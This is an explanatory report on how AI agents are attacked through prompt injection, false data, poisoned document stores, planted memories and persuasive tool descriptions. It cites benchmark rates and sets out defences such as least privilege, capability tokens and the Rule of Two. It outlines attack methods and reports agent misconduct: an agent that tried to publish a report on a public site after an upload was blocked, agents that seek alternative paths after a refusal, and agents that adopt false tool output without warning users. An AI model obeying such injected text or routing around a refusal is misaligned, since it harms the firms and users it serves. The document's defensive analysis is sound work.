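Anthropic's results come from its system card for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). OpenAI's are in its card for GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan has since started publishing its own tracker, and its results appear in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

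| Model | Anthropic's card, July 2026 | OpenAI's card, September 2026 | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – | – |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | – | – | 94.3% |

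Recent models are clearly better than earlier ones within each company's own results. A firm that chooses an open-weight model may take on much more risk, since open models generally did worse on the tracker and Nvidia's Nemotron was the most vulnerable.

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice in the table, with rates seven points apart. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from the rounds of early 2026 and warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Different attacks or a different model version could explain the gap. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% therefore don't establish that Astra is about four times as easy to hijack.

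### Repeated attempts

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier test of Claude Opus 4.5 with stronger attacks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100.

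If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The 38% is close to the measured rate, but the 99% is much too high, probably because 4.7% is an average over very different scenarios. Suppose that attacks never work in half the scenarios and have a 9.4% chance per attempt in the other half. The average for one attempt is still 4.7%, but the chance of at least one success is 31% after ten attempts and 50% after 100. This hypothetical example comes fairly close to the measured rates, which suggests that the model was very hard to hijack in some scenarios and nearly certain to be hijacked eventually in others.

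The type of task can produce a similar split. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. A firm that knows only an average rate can't tell whether its own use is one of the safe ones.

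An attack that fails may succeed when the attacker sends it again unchanged, because a model with sampling on can respond differently to the same email. When the Arena's organisers replayed successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

These tests probably overstate how quickly attackers learn, because participants in the Arena could see each response and adjust their text. Someone who emails a firm's agent may learn only whether the money arrives. But a failed email has almost no consequences for the sender unless somebody notices it.

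### A test with real accounts

The Arena used prepared conversations and simulated tools, but for LivePI, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban installed an agent called OpenClaw on a real server. They gave it working test accounts for email and chat, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They tried 169 attacks with each of five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attackers' goals included stealing protected information, weakening security settings and transferring money. Where a goal had a concrete effect, the researchers checked outgoing emails, transaction records or settings to see whether the agent had achieved it.

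Between 18 and 50 of the 169 attacks succeeded, depending on the model (10.7% to 29.6%). Success also depended heavily on where the agent found the text. Fifteen of the attacks were group chat messages from participants with unverified identities, and Zhao and colleagues report that these succeeded with every model. If all 15 worked each time, only three of the other 154 attacks (1.9%) succeeded against the model with the lowest total, and 35 (22.7%) succeeded against the model with the highest. A different mix of chat messages and emails would have produced very different totals for the same models.

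One possible reason an outsider's text can direct the agent is how the software labels chat messages. In discussing group chat, Zhao and colleagues point out that some systems pass outside content to the model in a role that carries instructions. A model that ranks instructions by source can't protect the user if the software presents a stranger's message as the user's own.

### Where the agent meets the text

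An injection can affect only the decisions that the agent makes after reading it. Rashidi tested how much this matters with 20 scenarios, each of which the agent could solve with three tool calls. The experiment placed an injection in the result of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth call. GPT-4o-mini ran at temperature zero, with these outcomes:

| Call whose result held the injection | Followed it | Resisted it | Finished before reaching it |
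|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 |

As the injection moved to later results, its success rate fell from 60% to 20%, then 10%, then zero, mainly because the agent finished its task without reading that far. When the agent did reach the injected text, it followed 12 of 18 injections in the first result and 4 of 7 in the second. With so few runs, that difference is too small to show that the model is less likely to follow later text. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none at any position, partly because it called fewer tools.

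Rashidi concludes that cleaning only the first tool result would stop 67% of the successful attacks. That holds for these trials, where 12 of the 18 successes came from the first result. But an attacker who knew about the cleaning would try to put the text in the second result instead, and an agent that needs 20 calls would read much more after the first result. The study is also small and inconsistent in places. Its abstract describes success rates as stable whatever the turn limit, but its design overview gives 10% with a limit of three turns and 65% with five.

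### Several rates for one model

Published rates are hard to compare across tests, as the results for individual models show.

| Model | One test | Another test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% of all attempts in the Arena | 45% of saved attacks that had defeated at least one model |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% for one attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark | 7.03% for one attempt by an adaptive attacker in a coding environment |
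| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark | 10.7% on average with injected compliance documents |

Gemini's two rates come from the same competition but cover different sets of attacks. The first includes every failed experiment, while the second leaves out attacks that never worked on any model. The Arena's overall rate also depends on whether attempts or submissions are counted, because participants could try a text several times before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

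For Claude Opus 4.8, the higher rate comes from an attacker that adjusts its text to the model. VentureBeat reports that extra safeguards brought it down to 2.09%, so results also depend on whether a test covers the model alone or the whole product. Anthropic's product safeguards can have a large effect. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the company's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of everything the agent might encounter, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

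*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models on documents with injected text. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the injections 10.7% of the time, GPT-4o 55.8%, and three small open-weight models more than 83% each. Sonnet 5 followed none of the injections that tried to override its instructions and 2% of those that tried to extract data, so other kinds must have worked much more often to bring its average to 10.7%. For a firm, the most useful rate is the one for the kind of attack that would hurt it, on the kind of content its agent reads.

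### Injections outside tests

People have also put injections on public web pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten that the security company Forcepoint found. Some were fairly harmless. One told AI systems not to answer questions about the page, and another told them to credit a particular person and recommend him for consulting work. Others were meant to delete an agent's files or obtain a secret access key. One contained a payment link and complete instructions for sending $5,000. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani thinks the exact amount and steps suggest that the writer meant it for immediate use, not just testing.

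Ten pages show that people attempt this, but not how often agents encounter such pages. The article mentions no agent that obeyed one. In the hypothetical accounts department, the payment rule would stop the $5,000 transfer because the recipient isn't an approved supplier.

In a test, OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack a working product, a vending machine in its own office that an AI agent runs on a system built by Andon Labs. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, The Hacker News reports. It got the price of an expensive item cut to $0.50, obtained a new $100 item at the same price, and had another customer's order cancelled. OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards went into testing. The machine's rules allowed prices as low as $0.50, so GPT-Red had made the agent choose the worst price it could without breaking the pricing rule.

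## Can a document mislead an agent without instructing it?

A fraudster can mislead an accounts-payable agent by emailing it a new account number for a supplier, without instructing it to do anything. If the agent uses that number, it still finds the invoice, pays the right amount, names the right supplier and reports the payment, all as the user asked, but the money goes to the wrong account.

This email contains no injected commands for a filter to detect. A more sophisticated filter wouldn't help much, because an honest supplier that had changed banks could send exactly the same words. Whether the email is fraudulent depends on who sent it and who owns the account, and the agent can't determine either from the wording. Training models to disregard instructions in retrieved content doesn't solve the problem either, since the agent is only using the email as information.

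### Altered results from three tools

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) measured how often agents accept false information from their tools. The researchers tested 14 models with web search, a *sub-agent* (a second language model that summarises documents for the first) and a program that runs code. They changed only the part of each tool result that mattered for the answer. For example, a search result might name Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one.

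The *adoption rate* is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer used the false content, counting only runs in which that content reached the agent.

| Tool | What the researchers changed | Average adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Gave a plausible wrong answer | 68.0% |
| Web search | Gave a made-up name or an implausible number | 36.9% |
| Web search | Gave the answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% |
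| Sub-agent | Replaced a main claim in the summary | 40.1% |
| Sub-agent | Added a false claim beside the true ones | 27.3% |
| Code | Made numbers wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% |
| Code | Made numbers wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% |

Agents accepted made-up names and implausible numbers almost three times as often as answers to unrelated questions, perhaps because a made-up name is at least the right kind of answer. A question asking for a chancellor's name could plausibly be answered with "Teslan Fengrave" but not with "11". A fraudster's account number also has the right form, so an agent might accept it for the same reason.

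An agent can reasonably believe a search engine about recent events, so a high adoption rate doesn't prove that agents rely on tools too much. Yang and colleagues therefore also calculated an *override rate*, which is the adoption rate on questions that the model usually answered correctly without the tool. For the most successful alteration with each tool, the override rate averaged 56.4% for search, 26.8% for the sub-agent and 33.5% for code. Stronger models did somewhat better. On a smaller set of search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted plausible errors about half the time, with override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%.

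The accounts-payable agent can't rely on its training to check a supplier's bank details, because no model learns them there. In the search test, models adopted retrieved claims more often about facts that change quickly than about facts that never change.

How the false content arrived mattered little for summaries, modestly for search, and greatly for arithmetic. Six models adopted wrong numbers in 40.2% of runs on average when the code tool returned them, but in only 1.8% when the same numbers came in the user's message, so the models could evidently do the sums. The set-ups also differed in whether the model had a tool to call, so the source of the numbers may not be the whole explanation. A firm that tests its agent by pasting false data into the prompt could therefore see the agent adopt that data much less often than it would in use.

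Agents often noticed that something was wrong. They tended to make more tool calls after a false result than after a correct one. In the runs where one Qwen model adopted a wrong number from the code tool, it had mentioned a conflict in its reasoning 96.0% of the time and the correct value 64.2% of the time. But across the search and code tasks, agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the final answers that contained false content. Without Muse Glimmer, which gave far more warnings than any other model, the figure was 1.5%.

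Asking agents to check results helped a little. An instruction to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption from 40.2% to 30.4% for code and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools returned correct results. An instruction to compare results with prior knowledge lowered adoption for search further, to 67.6%, but it also reduced accuracy with correct search results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Verification probably helped less with search because the researchers had chosen one false answer per question and rewritten the results to fit it, so a second search would have tended to repeat the error.

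Labels on the search results had only small effects, even with an instruction to consider them. Average adoption was 72.2% for results labeled Reuters, 72.0% for results labeled Reddit, and 70.3% for results labeled as having low reliability. It was 75.4% for results without labels or the instruction.

### Mistaking an outsider's text for a record

An agent can also be wrong about who made a statement. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) studies attacks that exploit this mistake.

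An email reaches an agent as a record with separate fields for the sender, the subject and the body. The mail service fills in the sender, while the body can contain anything. Ordinary software reads the record with a *parser*, a program that applies exact rules about where each field begins and ends. A language model receives the record as text and infers the boundaries. Sometimes it infers them wrongly and mistakes part of the body for a sender's name that the mail service supplied.

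Let $I$ stand for the instructions in the context, $T$ for trusted data such as the sender field, and $U$ for text that outsiders can write. An attacker adds text $A$ to $U$. In an instruction injection, the model $M$ behaves roughly as if $A$ were one of its instructions:

$$M(I,\;T,\;U+A)\approx M(I+A,\;T,\;U).$$

In what Choi and colleagues call *agent data injection*, it behaves roughly as if $A$ were trusted data:

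$$M(I,\;T,\;U+A)\approx M(I,\;T+A,\;U).$$

The plain email about the bank account can mislead the model even if the model makes neither mistake. The model can correctly treat the account number as an outsider's claim and still use it.

In a first test, the team gave six models simple tasks involving individual records and web pages, such as saying who had sent an email. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's data.

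| Model | Structured records | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

All six models date from 2025, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

The team then tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 in simulated email, banking and other office tasks. Instruction injections succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attempts, while data injections succeeded in 49.1% of 108. A filter trained to detect injected commands caught none of the 108. Another safeguard, which used a model to check whether the agent's actions fitted the user's request, let 94 of them pass because the actions did fit. A system that strictly tracked where each piece of data came from stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its ordinary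 tasks, down from 86.5%.

Choi and colleagues also demonstrated attacks on six products. Three web agents (Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser) clicked the wrong button on a page. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) mistook a stranger's comment for one by a project's maintainer and accepted a record of a code check that had never taken place. The coding agents asked the user for approval by default, but the reasoning they showed relied on the same false data.

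The researchers reported the attack to the vendors before publishing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, while Nanobrowser had not replied. Choi told The Hacker News that the three companies had confirmed the attack was valid, but that his team had not heard of any fix, "whether shipped or planned". At the time, there were no public reports of anyone using the attack outside research.

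### Poisoned document stores

False data can also sit in a document store long before the agent needs it. In an early attack, PoisonedRAG, researchers planted documents in a collection that a model searched. Five documents per question were enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time, according to *TRIS* (2026). *ToxicRAG* (2026) compares more recent attacks limited to one planted document per question. One of them describes the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as current, which is also how the bank-account email works.

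A planted document can do harm even if the model doesn't treat it as true. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that a document resembling the query can displace legitimate evidence from the search results, as the bank-account email displaced the phone-check rule.

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) measured how a single false article affects an agent's accuracy when the true ones remain available. They generated 15,476 articles about invented worlds, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and asked 587 questions about them. In one condition, placing a false article at the top of the agent's first set of search results reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%.

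Unlike the altered searches in the study by Yang and colleagues, these searches let agents discover the error, because several independent articles contained true claims and the agents could use their tools for up to 100 rounds. But GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls with the false article and 6.45 without it, and the models' stated confidence stayed high. The models are now old. Shah and Ozgur also put the false article first in the results themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get it ranked there, and they didn't test lower positions.

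### False memories

An agent's memory differs from a document store because the agent, or a program that monitors it, writes the entries. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) placed text in documents such as legal filings and code to make assistants save an invented fact about the user. That text worked like an instruction, but the saved entry was a plain statement, such as where the user wants exported files to go. By the next session, the document was no longer in the context, so a filter for commands would have had only the statement to examine.

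The chance that the attack affects a later task is

$$\Pr(\text{saved})\times\Pr(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{saved})\times\Pr(\text{used}\mid\text{retrieved}).$$

When the later task was related to the false memory, the software retrieved the memory 94% to 98% of the time, and agents then acted on it 60% to 89% of the time. The chance of saving the false memory varied much more. When a separate program managed the memory, that chance was 5.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 82.5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Multiplying the three rates gives about 3% for Sonnet and 63% for DeepSeek, consistent with the overall range of 3.0% to 66.0% that Pulipaka and colleagues report. For unrelated tasks, the attack succeeded at most 5% of the time.

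Instructions not to save memories from outside content worked well for some models but not others. When assistants managed their own memory, one optimised set of instructions lowered the rate of false conversational memories for Kimi K2.6 from 95.0% to 6.2%. An attack adapted to those instructions raised the rate to 64.6%.

*MemPoison* (2026) also found that false memories influence agents, shifting the responses of ten agents toward the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. The rates were higher when the false entry came through a tool result or another agent than when it came from the user. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories more readily makes agents easier to exploit, even though it is also what makes memory useful. But reported rates can depend on favourable conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and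 Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cautions that an earlier attack, which reportedly planted memories more than 95% of the time, was tested under largely idealised conditions.

Some companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants as a form of advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 prompts from 31 companies meant to influence an assistant's memory. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft did not count how many attempts succeeded, but says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

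### Persuasive tool descriptions

Agents also read tool descriptions before choosing a tool, and in public registries each tool's provider writes its description. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that adding one sentence to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it more than seven times as often as identical tools with their original descriptions. The sentence contained both praise for the tool and an instruction to call it whenever possible, so part of the effect may have come from the instruction.

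*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested praise that contained no instruction or checkable claim. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, had to choose between two tools for the same task. Combining four kinds of praise made the models pick the praised tool about 43 percentage points more often. A verifiable specification had about the same effect as one superlative. Listing order had a larger effect than praise. When the two tools were identical, the models picked the first 72 percentage points more often than the second.

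Praise sometimes led the models to pick a tool that couldn't do the job. When the tool's numeric limit was too small for the task (one email tool could reach only 3 of the 120 recipients), nano picked it in 16% of runs without praise and 51% with praise. But neither model picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language. Listing the limits in separate fields and removing the sales text raised nano's correct choices on numeric limits from 49% to 88%. In an exploratory experiment with five models, a warning that some tools were commercial partners changed only one model's choices.

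Wang describes the main results as provisional until raters have checked the phrases, and larger models may be harder to persuade. Still, the registry can use separate fields as a remedy without relying on the model's scepticism. When choosing a service to check bank details, the accounts-payable agent would be safer seeing which countries each service covers than reading that one is "world-class".

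### People believe false records too

Fraudsters emailed false bank details to human clerks long before firms had agents. Like an agent, a clerk who believes such an email can pay the wrong account without exceeding their permissions. An agent's vulnerability to false data therefore does not by itself show that a person would do the job more safely.

Shah and Ozgur also tested people, who used the same search tool as the agents and answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it, a much smaller drop than GPT-5's. But the sample was small and came from only one of the four invented worlds. Shah and Ozgur wanted to check that the questions were answerable, not to compare people with models in general. They also told participants that the world was synthetic, which may have made them more careful than a clerk paying invoices under time pressure.

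An agent can pay within seconds of reading the email, whereas a clerk who leaves the invoice until the afternoon gives a colleague a few hours to notice the problem and prevent the first payment. The eventual loss may be no larger with an agent, because paying faster doesn't increase the number of invoices the supplier sends.

The same error can also recur across many agents. If an email would fool one clerk in five, a fraudster who sends it to 100 firms will fool about 20 clerks. If all 100 firms instead use the same agent with random sampling off, and the contexts are nearly identical, the email will fool almost all of the agents or almost none. Real firms' contexts vary, so the results would be less uniform. But the fraudster can still test the email on a copy of the agent beforehand and rewrite it until it works, which isn't possible with a clerk.

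Agents are also poorly equipped to check who said what. A clerk's mail program displays the sender's address separately from the message, although clerks can still miss a small change in the address. A language model may confuse the address with the message, as models did in the data injection tests. A clerk may also know the supplier's bookkeeper and already have their phone number. An agent can check by phone only if the firm gives it a trusted number and a way to call. The firm could also have its payment software hold any transfer to a new account, whether a clerk or an agent requested it, until someone has phoned the supplier.

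## How far does narrower access limit the harm?

A hold on transfers to new accounts protects the firm even when the email has fooled the agent, because the payment software stops the transfer whatever the agent decides. A firm can block many other actions in the same way. But it can't remove the permissions the agent needs for its job, and an outsider may be able to exploit those, a problem programmers knew about long before language models.

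### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

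The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's rights, and no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file.

An ordinary access check passes such a call because it considers only the caller, the operation and the resource:

$$\text{check}(\text{compiler},\ \text{write},\ \text{billing file})=\text{allow}.$$

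What prompted the call is not among the inputs, whether that was a user's choice of file name or a stranger's email.

Tymshare first added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which are tokens that identify a resource and carry the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without rights to the billing file would have no capability for it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems are fundamentally different from access lists.

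The invented firm could apply this idea by having its payment tool accept a token for an entry in the supplier register instead of an account number. The agent would still choose which supplier to pay, but it could not give the tool the account number from the email.

Guidance from ASD's ACSC, the Australian cyber security centre, and its five partner agencies describes a hypothetical modern version of the confused deputy problem. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

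### Access for one task

The usual advice is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why this is hard for agents. A typical agent can use all its tools whatever the task. No developer knows in advance what access it will need, and the user who types the request may know little about security. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) proposes two layers of limits. A role sets the most an agent may ever do, and each step of a task gets only the tools it needs within that limit.

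OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes how temporary access can work. Starting a task creates a token that records the agent, the user and the permitted purpose. The agent's software then exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each for a specific resource and action. For the accounts-payable agent, a credential might cover one payment of 3,200 euros to one supplier and expire after ten minutes. If someone emailed the next day to request a second payment, the agent would have no valid credential to make it. But the email about the new bank account is part of the current task, so the agent can still pay the fraudster unless the credential also specifies the account number.

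In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The firm permits payments to that vendor, and the amount is within the limit, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. A credential limited to paying approved invoices would block the renewal, but standing permission to pay the vendor would not.

A person or a program has to write these limits for each task. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) generates them with one call to a language model, which receives the user's request and the list of tools but no retrieved content. Ordinary software then checks the agent's tool calls against the limits. With limits on tools and arguments, and with local reads exempt from checking, 4.3% of attacks succeeded and the system blocked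 8.8% of legitimate tasks. A simpler defence, in which a model only selects the tools for the task, let 6.5% of attacks succeed without blocking legitimate work, so the stricter system added only a little protection. Shavit estimated the share of legitimate tasks blocked by replay, and a live agent that could adjust after a refusal might lose fewer of them.

Software could also learn what users want. Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which data an agent should be able to share, and many gave it too much access or too little (*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*). A model trained on their choices predicted decisions with 85.1% accuracy, but it also learned from the choices that gave too much access.

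### Checks at every call

Software that checks permissions only at start-up may keep relying on a decision after the reason for it no longer applies. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a scheduling component in a customer-support system. The agent relies on stored permission decisions, so the attacker can reach account-management functions that should have required a new check each time. The agencies recommend checking identity and authorisation at every request.

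If the invented firm removes a supplier from its approved list at noon, a check at each call will refuse a payment to that supplier at 12:05, but a check made only at start-up might not. Both checks would approve the payment to the fraudster's account, because the supplier named in that payment is still on the list.

### The requesting user's rights

The agencies also mention a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The calendar service can prevent this by applying the requesting user's own rights as well as the agent's. Together with limits for the task, the actions still open are those that all three sets contain:

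$$G_{\text{effective}}=G_{\text{agent}}\cap G_{\text{user}}\cap G_{\text{task}}.$$

OpenAI advises enforcing authorisation at the resource, so here the payment system would check the clerk's own permissions. A clerk who may pay only stationery suppliers then couldn't use the agent to pay a building contractor. The same kind of check would also have protected Tymshare's billing file, because the user who named it had no right to write to it.

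Narrower access protects much less against the bank-account email, because the clerk makes the request and is allowed to pay this supplier. The fraudster who wrote the email has no rights in the firm's systems, but the systems never check his rights.

### Separate agents for reading and paying

The agencies recommend dividing work between roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In the accounts department, one agent could read the mail and fill in a form with the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount. A second agent would see only the form and make the payment. An email with instructions to make a payment would then reach an agent that has no payment tool.

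The reading agent can still put false information in the form. It can enter the fraudster's account number, which would look like any other entry, or copy an instruction into a comments field, if the form has those fields. The separation therefore protects the firm best when the form has few fields and other software can verify each one, for instance by comparing the amount with the purchase order.

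### Limits on spending and recipients

The agent's limit of 5,000 euros applies to each payment. If it can make 40 payments a day, it can lose up to 200,000 euros. With $n$ payments a day, a limit of $m$ on each, and a daily cap of $D$, the most it can lose in a day is

$$\min(nm,\ D).$$

A daily cap of 10,000 euros would reduce the largest possible loss in a day by 95%, but it would also block legitimate payments on a busy day. OpenAI uses the term *maximum completed effect* for the worst result an agent can cause before another independent decision.

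Recipient limits can remove the threat from the email entirely, provided that the list identifies the account as well as the supplier. A real product has had a gap like the one in the invented payment. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, describes an attack on Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which by default could send data only to certain internet domains. Researchers had the agent upload a user's files to Anthropic's own domain, which was on the list, but to an account that an attacker controlled.

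An entry on a list of trusted domains can also become wrong after someone adds it. Salesforce's AgentForce trusted a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received customer data there. Checking the list at every request would not have helped, because the list still included that domain.

### What the agent does after a refusal

Suppose the firm adds account numbers to its payment rule, and the agent tries to pay the new account in 20% of runs, as in the first invoice table. The rule blocks the payment, and the refusal enters the agent's context as a tool result. The agent might then pay the account on file or ask a person. If it has permission to edit the supplier register, it might add the new account there and repeat the payment, which the rule would now allow.

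*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a denial. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an internal example. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check stopped it. A firm therefore has to examine what its agent's permissions allow in combination. The agencies say agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and a payment agent that can edit the list of approved accounts can in effect do so.

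Developers can also instruct or train the model to use less access than it has. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests instructions to prefer less privileged tools, and proposes training models to use greater privileges only as a last resort. Planning may also help, since in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), three of four models generally resisted injections better when they wrote a plan first. DeepSeek-v3 was the exception. With all of these methods, the agent can still take any action its permissions allow.

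### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Other rules restrict which capabilities an agent may have at the same time. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker who wants to steal data needs all three, because his text has to reach the agent, the agent has to be able to read the data, and the data has to get out. Many tools can send data out, even one that only loads an image from a web address, because the address can contain the stolen data.

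Willison doesn't trust filters to make the combination safe. He calls blocking 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security. Removing any one of the three capabilities stops this kind of theft, no matter how persuasive the text is.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers more kinds of harm. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

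- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" includes making a payment or deleting a file, so the rule also covers attacks that steal no data. An agent that needs all three properties requires human approval or another reliable check.

The accounts-payable agent has all three. It reads outsiders' email, has access to financial records and sends money. The firm could remove any one of them, at a cost:

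| Property removed | How the firm could do it | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| A: untrustworthy inputs | Give the agent only invoices that staff have verified | Automatic handling of new mail, such as a supplier's note about a duplicate invoice |
| B: sensitive access | Run the agent on invented records in a test system | All real payments |
| C: outward action | Let the agent prepare payments for a person to send | Payments without supervision |

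The rule excludes some agents that people would find very useful. An email assistant can't do all three of reading mail from any sender, searching the user's inbox and sending replies without supervision. The travel assistant in Meta's example needs the user to confirm every booking. An unattended coding agent with access to production systems can't read freely from the web, so Meta proposes filtering its sources by author. Meta concedes that background work will be hard to fit into the rule, since stopping to ask a person may be disruptive or ineffective.

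An agent can sometimes change its configuration partway through a session. For example, it might research a question on the web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. What it read on the web stays in its context, but it can no longer send the files anywhere.

### Harm with only two properties

Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that untrustworthy input and the power to change state can do harm together without any private data. He was criticising a Meta diagram that marked this pair as safe. For example, if an agent with no access to private data reads public reviews of a shop and updates the opening hours on the shop's website, a false review could lead it to announce that the shop has closed for good.

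An agent that reads private data and untrusted content is safer if it can't take any outward action, but it can still mislead its user. Although OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits ChatGPT's outbound requests, OpenAI warns, in a passage that Willison quotes, that injected text could still affect "the behavior or accuracy of a response". For example, if a clerk asks which account to pay and the agent repeats a fraudster's account number from the injected text, the clerk may send the money himself.

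Excluding untrusted input doesn't prevent the agent's own mistakes, and it is hard to do completely. Meta suggests accepting mail only from trustworthy senders, but a fraudster may have broken into a supplier's mailbox. The rule also applies to one session at a time, so an account number saved from an email can reappear in a later session that opens no email. To follow the rule, the firm would have to treat the agent's memory as untrusted input too.

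Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, which is the right way to use it because the rule doesn't distinguish an agent that can pay 50 euros from one that can pay 50,000.

### What an approver sees

Human approval lets a firm keep all three properties. In the first invoice table, the agent asked a person in 30% of runs with the email. But the agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. A rule requiring approval for new accounts would bring in a person every time.

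The approver also needs the right information. Suppose a clerk sees a request to pay the supplier 3,200 euros, with the new account number. The supplier and amount match the invoice, and few clerks know their suppliers' account numbers by heart. The screen doesn't show that the number came from an email that morning. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

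OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. That would help with many actions, but here the destination is an account number that looks like any other. A better approval request would show the account on file beside the new one and give the source of each.

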